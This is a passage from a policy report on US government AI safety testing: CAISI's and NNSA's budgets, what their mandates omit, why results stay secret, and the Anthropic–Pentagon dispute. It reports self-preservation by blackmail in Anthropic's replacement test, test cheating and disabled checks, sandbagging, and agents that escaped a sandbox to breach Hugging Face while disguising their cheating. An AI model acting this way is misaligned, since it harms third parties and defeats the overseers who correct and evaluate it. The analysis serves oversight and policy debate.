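| Yearly funding | About $15 million in fiscal 2026, a third of it from a loan | About $80–90 million |
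| Staff | Perhaps 30 or slightly more | Roughly 100 or more |
| Reported testing | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 advanced models, in DSIT's report for 2025–26 |
| Power to delay a release | None | None |

The two counts of testing measure different things, so they do not show that CAISI accomplishes more with fewer resources. Money probably explains much of why UK AISI could spend months attacking OpenAI's safeguards and meet the company's engineers every week. Salaries seem to explain less of the difference. Apart from its senior leaders, UK AISI pays at most £145,000 (about $195,000), far less than AI companies offer. CAISI also has strong researchers, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. But it has fewer of them, and they also have to study foreign models and write standards.

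IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and $84 million to do everything the AI Action Plan asks of it. IFP is campaigning for the increase, but the administration's own budget request supports the lower estimate. In January 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration then asked Congress to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal 2027. At the same time, it proposed cutting NIST's laboratory programs overall by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. A House bill on CAISI would authorize only $20 million because the appropriations committee set a ceiling.

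CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of NIST has also run the center since then. OpenAI, which wants a capable testing partner, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. NIST's careers page, last updated on September 30, lists six teams at the center, none of which was hiring.

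## Which findings and which developers the channel misses

CAISI's budget limits how thoroughly it can test a model. Its instructions from Lutnick and its agreements with companies limit what it tests for and whose models it sees. AI companies and outside testers looked for at least seven kinds of dangerous result in 2025, and federal bodies had a clear assignment for five of them.

| Kind of finding | Federal body with a mandate | Public evidence that it acted in 2025 | What it could do |
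|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | NNSA | Strong: red-teaming and the classifier, though the results are secret | Test models in secret settings and give developers warning signs to look for |
| Chemical | CAISI, with help from TRAINS agencies | Weak: Anthropic used its analysis, which nobody published | Test models and advise developers |
| Biological | CAISI, with help from TRAINS agencies | Moderate: tests of Claude Opus 4 and its classifiers | Test models and attack their safeguards |
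| Cyber | CAISI, with help from TRAINS agencies | Moderate: tests of both partners' models, with few published results | Test models and advise developers |
| Security of AI agents | CAISI | Strong: two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed | Attack products and report the flaws |
| Misalignment | None by name | No known response to a company's finding; a study of cheating in CAISI's own tests | Fund research; test if CAISI reads its mandate broadly and the developer agrees |
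| Automation of AI research | None by name | Weak: a test of Claude Opus 4's autonomous abilities before its release | Test if CAISI reads its mandate broadly and the developer agrees |

The public record on chemical weapons is weak, but Anthropic's use of CAISI's analysis shows that government specialists did some work in this area. CAISI could fill much of the gap by publishing a yearly summary of its tests, without any change to its duties.

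CAISI's assignments omit misalignment and the automation of AI research, and both omissions are fairly new. In his October 2024 memorandum, Biden told the AI Safety Institute to test whether models could act maliciously on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models. The 2023 reporting duty also covered a model's ability to copy itself. By June 2025 that duty had ended and the memorandum's status was unclear, and Lutnick left both subjects off CAISI's task list.

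Automated research matters to security agencies because a model that can do AI researchers' work could make dangerous abilities follow one another more quickly. Anthropic tests for this capability as part of its autonomy evaluations, using tasks such as training a language model. Both governments' institutes also tested Claude Opus 4's autonomous capabilities before its release, but there is no public evidence of whether CAISI continued such tests after it was renamed.

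### The blackmail test

The best-known misalignment finding of 2025 came from a test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

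Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Claude's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied the new system had different values. Earlier Claude models also resorted to blackmail, but less often.

The 84% rate applies to one contrived scenario, which Anthropic designed so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When Claude Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic found that such extreme actions were rare and hard to elicit in the finished model, which almost always described its actions openly. The company concluded that its concerns did not amount to a major new risk.

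Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had been more alarmed by an early version of the model. It found that this version tried to write self-spreading malware, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic attributed most of this behavior to the early version's excessive obedience to harmful instructions, a problem Anthropic said it later corrected. Anthropic had no Apollo results for the final model but believed, based on similar tests, that it behaved about as well as others on the market.

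No federal body was assigned to receive these results. Officials could read about the blackmail in the public system card, but nobody in the government had instructions to assess the result, ask for the transcripts or repeat the test on other companies' models.

Repeating the test would have been useful to the government as a customer, since an agency that plans to let a model read its staff's email would want to know which models misuse what they find there. A federal tester might still have decided, as Anthropic did, that the finding warranted further study but no restriction on the model.

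### How to read "demonstrable risks"

Lutnick gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of "demonstrable risks". A narrow reading of his words excludes misalignment, partly because he asked for evaluations of "capabilities", and a misalignment test measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

In the same statement, the U.S. Department of Commerce assigned CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. Under the narrow reading, CAISI would have a clear instruction to look for such behavior in a Chinese model but not in an American one.

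But Lutnick's list was open-ended, and in the same statement the department promised to identify threats within systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad". The blackmail was also demonstrable in the ordinary sense, since Anthropic produced it in most runs. By that standard it was better established than the biological danger behind that year's new safeguards. Anthropic had not demonstrated, however, that the behavior would occur in normal use. CAISI could probably have tested for misalignment without new instructions, but no stated duty required it to.

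The AI Action Plan is evidence that the administration took the subject seriously as research. In the plan, the White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defense. It recommended that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The program would cover interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks) and control, which includes ways to prevent harm from a model that nobody can fully trust. According to the plan's text in AGORA, the agencies should also organize a hackathon for academics to test AI systems for transparency, control and security flaws.

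Nonnecke's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* describes the plan's national security evaluations as covering models that might "behave unpredictably". That reading is generous, because the White House discussed unpredictability in the plan's research section, while its recommendations on testing concern CBRN weapons, explosives, cyberattacks and security vulnerabilities. A research program could eventually give CAISI better tests, but it would not establish where a developer should take a worrying result or what an official should do with one.

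CAISI then studied cheating by models directly, because it was affecting CAISI's own measurements. In late 2025 its staff built a tool to search the records of past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman reported in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that some models had searched the internet for the answers to cybersecurity challenges, and others had disabled the checks on their code. In an internal test where models had to exploit a specific software flaw, some instead crashed the server with a flood of traffic or a similar attack, and the automatic grader counted this as success.

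Cheating produced at least 4.8% of the results in that internal test. On two public tests, the rate was 0.3% or less for each type of cheating. All of these figures are minimums, since the search may have missed cases.

CAISI's staff treated the cheating as a threat to accurate measurement. In NIST's *Background* to the study, they wrote that they had not tried to judge whether a model understood that it was breaking the rules, and they called a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions "a separate and important issue". The study is good evidence that CAISI had the skills and records to investigate misalignment, but weaker evidence that anyone had asked it to.

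### Should security agencies deal with misalignment?

A narrow mandate is defensible. NNSA can contribute nuclear secrets, but no agency has comparable secret knowledge about why models deceive people. Private groups were already studying such risks in 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 for the risk of a catastrophic loss of control, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). CAISI also has a small staff, so taking on another difficult subject might weaken its weapons work.

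This division of labor is a problem because a misaligned model could make the weapons tests unreliable. A model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, if it can tell that a high score would lead to new restrictions. Apollo found that the early version of Claude Opus 4 was capable of this. Anthropic thought it implausible that the finished model was generally hiding its abilities, and METR reached a similar view of GPT-5 after using an AI to review its reasoning. But testers have to check for sandbagging, because otherwise a low score on a biology test could mean either that the model is harmless or that it is concealing what it knows.

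A model that disobeys can also be a security threat itself, much like an employee who misuses a password. CAISI moved some way toward this view in January 2026, when it asked the public for information on the security of AI agents. According to MeriTalk, CAISI asked, among other things, how to test, monitor and constrain agents in real use. Apollo Research's reply, in *All Governance Papers*, recommends faster research on scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own goals) and on ways to handle models that recognize when they are being tested.

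UK AISI, a British government institute, has already shown that a government tester with enough money can check AI models for cheating. In July 2026, CyberScoop reported that the institute had given hacking challenges to five OpenAI and Anthropic models and watched for cheating. All five attempted to cheat, and they did not reliably admit it when asked.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best evidence for treating disobedience as a security matter came that same month, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the agents could reach a server inside OpenAI that supplied software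 packages.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents had begun leaving notes for each other on that server during training in May. They also found a way to reach the internet through it. OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July after the agents' activity crashed it, but they soon set up a new message board. On July 10, one agent found 14 Hugging Face passwords or similar credentials exposed online and shared them. Agents then used previously unknown software flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and copied some private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

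The agents were trying to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they had found a trick that produced the hidden text for any task within four hours. They had read online that the grader might also check how they got the text, so they spent days trying to make their answers look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the grader did not make this check, and the intrusion earned the agents nothing. About 1,200 agents used the message board.

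No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope", and some others refused to take part. CAISI had described milder versions of the same conduct eight months earlier. NIST's background page cites a test by the company Scale AI in which models looked up answers online. The models' scores fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face.

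The incident does not prove that a federal misalignment test would have prevented the break-in, and ordinary precautions inside OpenAI might have been enough to prevent it. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, given them tasks that were sometimes impossible and reduced their safeguards. In later experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the set-up and instructions from its public product. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but had not applied them to these evaluations. It concluded that the current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had alerted the company on June 27.

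But the incident does undermine the idea that misalignment is not a security agency's concern. A capability test might have shown that these models could break into a company, but not that they would do so unprompted. The federal response still emphasized capability. In early August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

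Private organizations remained responsible for investigating the agents' motives. Hugging Face said in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, whose usual job is to find a human culprit. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's invitation but could not query the main model. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had limited the investigation to one week of activity and a set list of questions. One wanted the law to require access after serious incidents.

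METR has asked companies to keep systematic records of such episodes and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. It had already documented dozens of others across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Developers without an agreement

In 2025, only OpenAI and Anthropic had announced testing agreements with CAISI. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, which covers the May 2026 expansion, names no other earlier partners. Microsoft's absence probably mattered least, because its main AI products relied heavily on OpenAI's models. Google and xAI were building their own frontier models. They were two of the four companies that won Pentagon contracts in the summer of 2025, but neither had announced an agreement to let Commerce test its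 models.

CAISI may have tested their products anyway, since anyone can pay to use a public model. But it needs the developer's help to get an early version or one without safeguards.

In June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to federal reviews, and the administration was pressing it to join, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta replied that it hoped to sign soon, according to *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026), published the same day. It is unclear whether Meta later signed with CAISI. Voluntary pressure works better on a company of Meta's size, which has a reputation in Washington to protect, than it would on a start-up that few officials have heard of. No smaller American developer appears to have announced an agreement.

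This may be a sensible use of a small staff as long as the largest companies are well ahead. It becomes riskier as matching an older frontier model gets cheaper, because a small firm can then offer abilities that worried CAISI a year earlier, without the safeguards that CAISI helped the larger firms repair.

### Open-weight and internal models

Testing before release matters most for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. A user can remove its safeguards, and a classifier on the developer's servers cannot monitor a copy running elsewhere. Safeguard repairs like those CAISI helped with in 2025 are of little use once people have their own copies. The White House nevertheless wrote in the Action Plan that whether to release an open model is "fundamentally up to the developer", and encouraged such models because start-ups and researchers benefit from them.

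CAISI can study open models, including Chinese ones, without the developer's permission. Its NIST page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Such an assessment can warn the government and potential users, but it comes too late to influence the release. Tests of closed American models may give earlier warning, but perhaps not much earlier, since OpenAI expects open models to match the hacking abilities of its July agents soon.

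Models that a company uses only internally are easier to overlook. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. The 2024 agreements are designed around public releases, so a company has no obvious point at which to submit a model with no release date. NIST has announced that CAISI evaluated some unreleased models, so companies can share them if they choose. There is no public indication that CAISI examined the OpenAI research model before July.

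Apollo's advice about the early version of Claude Opus 4 already treated internal use as a risk in May 2025. Developers often give models they use internally access to their own code and computers, and may run them with weaker safeguards than customers get, as OpenAI did. A government that waits for a model's release could miss the period when the model can most easily cause damage.

California has gone further than the federal government. Anthropic's compliance framework for the state's SB 53, published in December 2025, covers sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them as well as CBRN and cyber threats. The law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Since January 2026, a state emergency agency has had a legal right to information about internal models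 that CAISI can only request.

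## Who gets to see the results

When a federal agency tests a model, the developer usually learns something about the outcome, but other companies, Congress, outside researchers and the public learn much less. NNSA has published none of its findings on Claude. CAISI publishes detailed reports on Chinese models, but since 2024 most public information about its tests of American models has come from the companies or from comparisons in those reports.

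### What NNSA tells Anthropic and what Anthropic publishes

Anthropic kept the findings of its 2024 NNSA tests from the public. It told Axios that it planned to share them with other organizations but does not appear to have said since whether it did. Anthropic itself sees only NNSA's high-level metrics and guidance, so it cannot check whether a weapons specialist misjudged one of Claude's answers. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that the tests took place and influenced Claude's safeguards, but not how many questions NNSA asked, whether newer models did better than older ones, or whether anything alarmed the testers.

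Anthropic is much more open about biology. It withholds some scores and thresholds as too sensitive, but it gives its complete assessment to its external red-teamers and evaluators, so at least a few people outside the company can look for mistakes. It cannot share nuclear results that it does not have. The error rates it published for the nuclear classifier do not measure Claude's nuclear knowledge.

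### CAISI's reports on American and Chinese models

CAISI's predecessor was more open about its partners. In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both tested before release. UK AISI still lists the two reports. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed voluntary testing agreements that August, so such agreements evidently don't have to prevent testers from publishing.

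After that, the American side turned to Chinese models. The table combines NIST's list of CAISI's work, which is not quite complete, with other pages from the two institutes.

| Published | Subject | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), with UK AISI | United States |
| December 2024 | o1, with UK AISI | United States |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek's models | China |
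| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | China |
| August 2026 or later | GLM-5.3 | China |

Since Lutnick renamed the center in June 2025, it has published six reports on Chinese models and apparently none devoted to an American one. In early May 2026, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it had published only the first five reports in the table by then.

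The reports on Chinese models can be very detailed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) runs to 21 pages. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The two institutes published this on July 23, up to four days before the developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights.

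These reports use American models as a standard of comparison. In December 2025, CAISI reported that GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks in a hacking test called Cybench, against 46.9% for Claude Opus 4 and 40.0% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Its comparisons covered hacking, programming, science and mathematics, but did not show how much either American model would help someone make a biological weapon, the concern that prompted the companies' new safeguards that year. CAISI (2026) came a little closer when it found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American reference models.

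The Kimi K3 assessment gives results for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them in the text. The institutes tested closed American models with some safeguards switched off, which normally requires the developer's help. Results from the partnerships can therefore reach the public, at least as averages that do not identify a company.

The record supports the charge that the US government publishes its findings on rivals' models but keeps those on partners' models private. Part of the difference has an innocent explanation. CAISI can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it without promising anyone confidentiality, and Lutnick specifically told the center to assess adversaries' systems. Publishing the reports also warns American businesses about products they might otherwise adopt. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* highlighted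 security weaknesses as well as censorship.

But this does not explain everything. CAISI also had scores for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and used them only for comparison. UK AISI depends on the goodwill of the same American companies, yet in April 2026 it published its own evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI could presumably have negotiated similar terms, as its predecessor did in 2024. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies objected or CAISI chose not to ask.

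In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment about five weeks later, so the pause either was short or did not cover Chinese models. CAISI does not appear to have published a report on an American model since the pause.

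In the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the pause and asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build tests. His source for the pause was the newspaper report, which suggests that even a senator may have to learn about CAISI's instructions from the press.

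No party appears to have released the full text of an agreement with CAISI. The public has only summaries, such as Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which describes the research the company plans to do with CAISI. The full text might show who decides what CAISI can publish, including whether a developer can veto a report, and whether CAISI may pass its results to other agencies or to Congress. Publishing those clauses would not reveal anything about a model.

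### Why the law keeps some results secret

Classification is the most familiar legal reason for secrecy. Officials can classify information if its release would damage national security, and a developer cannot lift that restriction. Classification explains much of NNSA's silence, but it is a poor explanation for CAISI's in 2025, because Lutnick had put the center in charge of unclassified evaluations.

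Trade secrets are a better explanation for why CAISI doesn't publish some results. Testers may see unreleased models, internal documents and details of how a company's safeguards work. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to disclose confidential business information without authority, and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request government records, exempts such information from release. But trade secrecy prevents publication only if the company doesn't agree to it.

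Information about nuclear weapons comes under a much stricter rule. Most information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this applies no matter who creates the information, even a student working alone from public sources. Anyone who communicates it intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so, can go to prison. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law.

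The government tested this power in 1979, when it tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had written it from public material and interviews. The Energy Department argued that the danger lay in combining ideas that nobody had published together before, and a judge temporarily blocked the article. The government dropped the case later that year after other publications printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the rule is compatible with free speech.

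A language model can combine public facts much as Morland did. If Claude produced a correct weapon design, the text could be restricted information even if Claude's training data contained no secrets. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights of an open-weight model might also be restricted if users could retrieve such information from them. With a closed model, whose developer can filter the answers, the restriction might apply only to the output.

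Zhang and Henderson see "a high chance" that a court would find a developer liable for such an output. That seems too confident, because the 1979 case they rely on ended with a temporary order against a magazine that knew what it was about to print, while a developer may not know what its model has told a user. They argue that the judge took a broad view of what a publisher has "reason to believe", and that companies' own warnings about nuclear risk could be used against the companies. If they are right, developers have a legal reason to say less about the danger.

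The rule also makes NNSA's work unusually hard to check. Nobody could safely publish a transcript containing a correct weapon design, and an outside researcher who repeated the test might not know which answers were illegal to share. The Atomic Energy Act is therefore a good reason to withhold transcripts. But it is a weak reason to withhold every conclusion, because a general one, such as that Claude gave beginners no significant help beyond public sources, contains no design information.

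### The 2026 framework and the refusal to release it

In 2026 the government extended secrecy from test results to the rules for testing. Trump's June order told agencies to create a classified benchmark for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". It also told them to write a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to those models and for choosing "trusted partners" who could use them before the public. The order did not designate the framework as classified.

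Officials finished the framework by August 1, explained it to a small group of companies and declined to publish it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) cites an unnamed White House official who acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) added that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

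This kind of secrecy can weaken a voluntary system. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about what they were joining. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which had welcomed the 2025 Action Plan's cooperative approach, called the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

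Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, requested the documents under FOIA on August 7 and sued four federal bodies on September 1. CAISI and NNSA were not among the defendants, so the case does not directly concern their tests. In mid-September the government produced 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". That month more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they warned that a lack of accountability would probably weaken public trust in the government.

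The government refused in a letter dated October 30, which became news in early November. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

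- The seven-page framework itself, dated July 31. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileges that protect internal and presidential deliberations.
- A seven-page draft executive order dated May 24. This was the only record the government offered on the legal authority for the framework.
- Forty-six pages of messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could have early access. The government said it had drawn the names from customer lists that companies supplied in confidence.

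The case for withholding the customer lists is fairly strong, but the case for withholding the framework looks weaker. FOIA's national security exemption applies only to properly classified records, and an official had called the framework unclassified in August. Officials may have classified it later, or the remark may have been careless. The deliberative process privilege usually protects drafts and advice given before a decision, but the White House had said the framework was complete. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* reported that defenders of the secrecy described the document as still evolving, which might help the government's argument. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

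### What disclosure and secrecy each cost

Some results other than jailbreaks are also risky to publish. Test questions lose their value once models can look up the answers online. An attacker could use even a score alone to choose which product to try first. Companies may also show testers less if they expect what they share to be published.

The Kimi K3 assessment suggests that officials can manage these risks when they want to. Shortly before anyone could download the model, the two institutes published how often it could carry out a network attack. A similar figure for a closed American model would probably be less dangerous to publish, because its developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. Publication might embarrass the companies more, but that is not a security reason to withhold the figure.

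Secrecy is a problem mainly because testers make mistakes. CAISI's automatic grader once counted crashed servers as successful hacks, and other researchers can learn from that error because CAISI published it. If NNSA made a similar error in testing Claude, probably nobody outside the project would find it.

Protect Democracy compares the government's silence with the disclosures that followed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis. Outside evaluators still could not find out whether the federal framework tests for the same behavior, so they might duplicate the government's work or wrongly assume that it had covered the problem. UK AISI showed that a government body can also be open about its own failures when it published an incident report after agents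 in one of its cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

### Ways to disclose part of the results

The easiest step would be to publish the rules and keep the test questions secret. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Protect Democracy asked for much the same thing and did not seek the classified benchmark or thresholds. If the rules were public, smaller developers could decide whether to take part, and Congress could see what powers the agencies believe they have.

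Summaries would reveal more about the models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of test results to show how AI abilities are changing. Combining the results protects individual companies but hides which has the weakest safeguards. CAISI could be more specific by stating which models it tested, whether it had versions without safeguards, how serious its findings were and whether the developer fixed the problems before release. It could wait to publish until the fixes were complete. NNSA could publish an even shorter statement on whether each new Claude model gives more weapons-related help than the last.

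Readers of a summary still have to trust the agency that wrote it. Reviewers with security clearances who work for neither NNSA nor Anthropic could check the evidence behind it. NNSA used this method in 2006, when it had JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, review its laboratories' research on how long the plutonium parts of nuclear weapons last. It released an unclassified summary of their conclusions. A review of the Claude tests could work the same way and also determine whether NNSA had asked the right questions.

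Reports to congressional committees would give the findings to people who can change the law or an agency's budget. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (August 2026), U.S. senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on access to AI models, "with a classified annex if necessary". A yearly report on CAISI's and NNSA's tests could follow that format. But committees have few specialists of their own and would depend on the agencies to say which findings were serious. Members alarmed by the classified part could hold a closed hearing or demand changes, but they could not tell voters what they had read.

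## Whether the arrangement survives a dispute with the government

Disclosing test results is useful only while the testing continues. In 2025 the security channel had not yet been through a serious public break between the administration and either OpenAI or Anthropic. Supporters could then call it stable, because it had outlasted a change of president, and voluntary, because no law required anyone to take part. Anthropic had such a break in February 2026, and less than four months later the Commerce Department forced two of its models offline.

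### The quarrel over military use

The Pentagon had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million and wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, reported that the company rejected a late compromise because the wording would have let officials disregard those limits "at will". On February 26 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demand. Salem, citing the Washington Post, reported that the argument peaked over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a missile heading for the United States in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

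The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Most had to stop at once, but the Pentagon got six months because Claude was already part of some military systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The designation became official in early March (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). The government's central purchasing agency also ended the deal that had offered Claude to all three branches (Axios, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*).

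Shortly after Trump's announcement, OpenAI said it would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the contract prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. If he described the terms correctly, the limits alone may not explain why the government broke with Anthropic.

The dispute was not about whether Claude could help someone build a weapon. But Trump's instruction covered Anthropic's technology in general, which government testers were also using.

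### What became of the nuclear testing

After the order, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". NNSA's red-teaming plausibly counted as a use, because its staff had to run Claude in a government cloud. The spokesperson did not say whether the tests had stopped, and officials may not have known. QOSHE's *‘Nobody really knows’* (2026), a copy of an article from The Hill, reports that agencies were still working from informal directives nearly three weeks after Trump's announcement.

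Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced how the review ended, or whether NNSA has tested any Claude model since. Anthropic's July system card has no nuclear section. The section might have disappeared even without the dispute, because the company's new safety policy, which dropped the nuclear threshold, took effect three days before Trump's order.

The classifier could probably outlast the partnership, because Anthropic runs it on its own systems and already has NNSA's list of warning signs. But without NNSA, the company would have no weapons specialists to update the list or judge what weapons information a new model could reveal. Anthropic has released several stronger models since February, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone with the necessary clearance has checked them.

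The best evidence that the 2025 arrangement was not stable is that an argument over a military contract put a nuclear safety project under review, and the public never learned the outcome. Advocates of legal duties can reasonably say that a statute would have helped, since Congress could require NNSA to test leading models regardless of what the Pentagon thinks of their developers. The AI Now critics had worried that sales to the government would distort claims about safety, but in this case losing a sale endangered the testing.

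### CAISI's agreement and the court cases

CAISI's work seems to have fared better. Its renegotiated agreement with Anthropic was "ongoing" on May 5, less than ten weeks after Trump told agencies to stop using the company's technology. CAISI cannot test Claude without using it, so officials either read the order as banning only purchases of Claude or made an exception. By then they had a strong reason to want access, because Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was too good at hacking to release. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that the White House itself had led an improvement in relations.

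The agreement's survival is only limited evidence that a technical partnership can withstand a political fight, though supporters of cooperation can cite it. An agreement can remain in force while little happens under it, and CAISI has not said how many Claude models it received that March and April. The contrast with NNSA also suggests that survival depended on which department was involved. Commerce said it wanted the testing to continue, while the Energy Department announced only a review.

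The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, published by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in November 2026, describes the rulings. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

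A majority of the appeals judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That worry is understandable for a military customer, but the same ability let Anthropic rebuild its biological classifiers after government testers broke them in 2025. The Pentagon would consider a developer a safer supplier if it could not alter its model after delivery, but that developer would be a much less useful partner for CAISI.

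### The June order on early access

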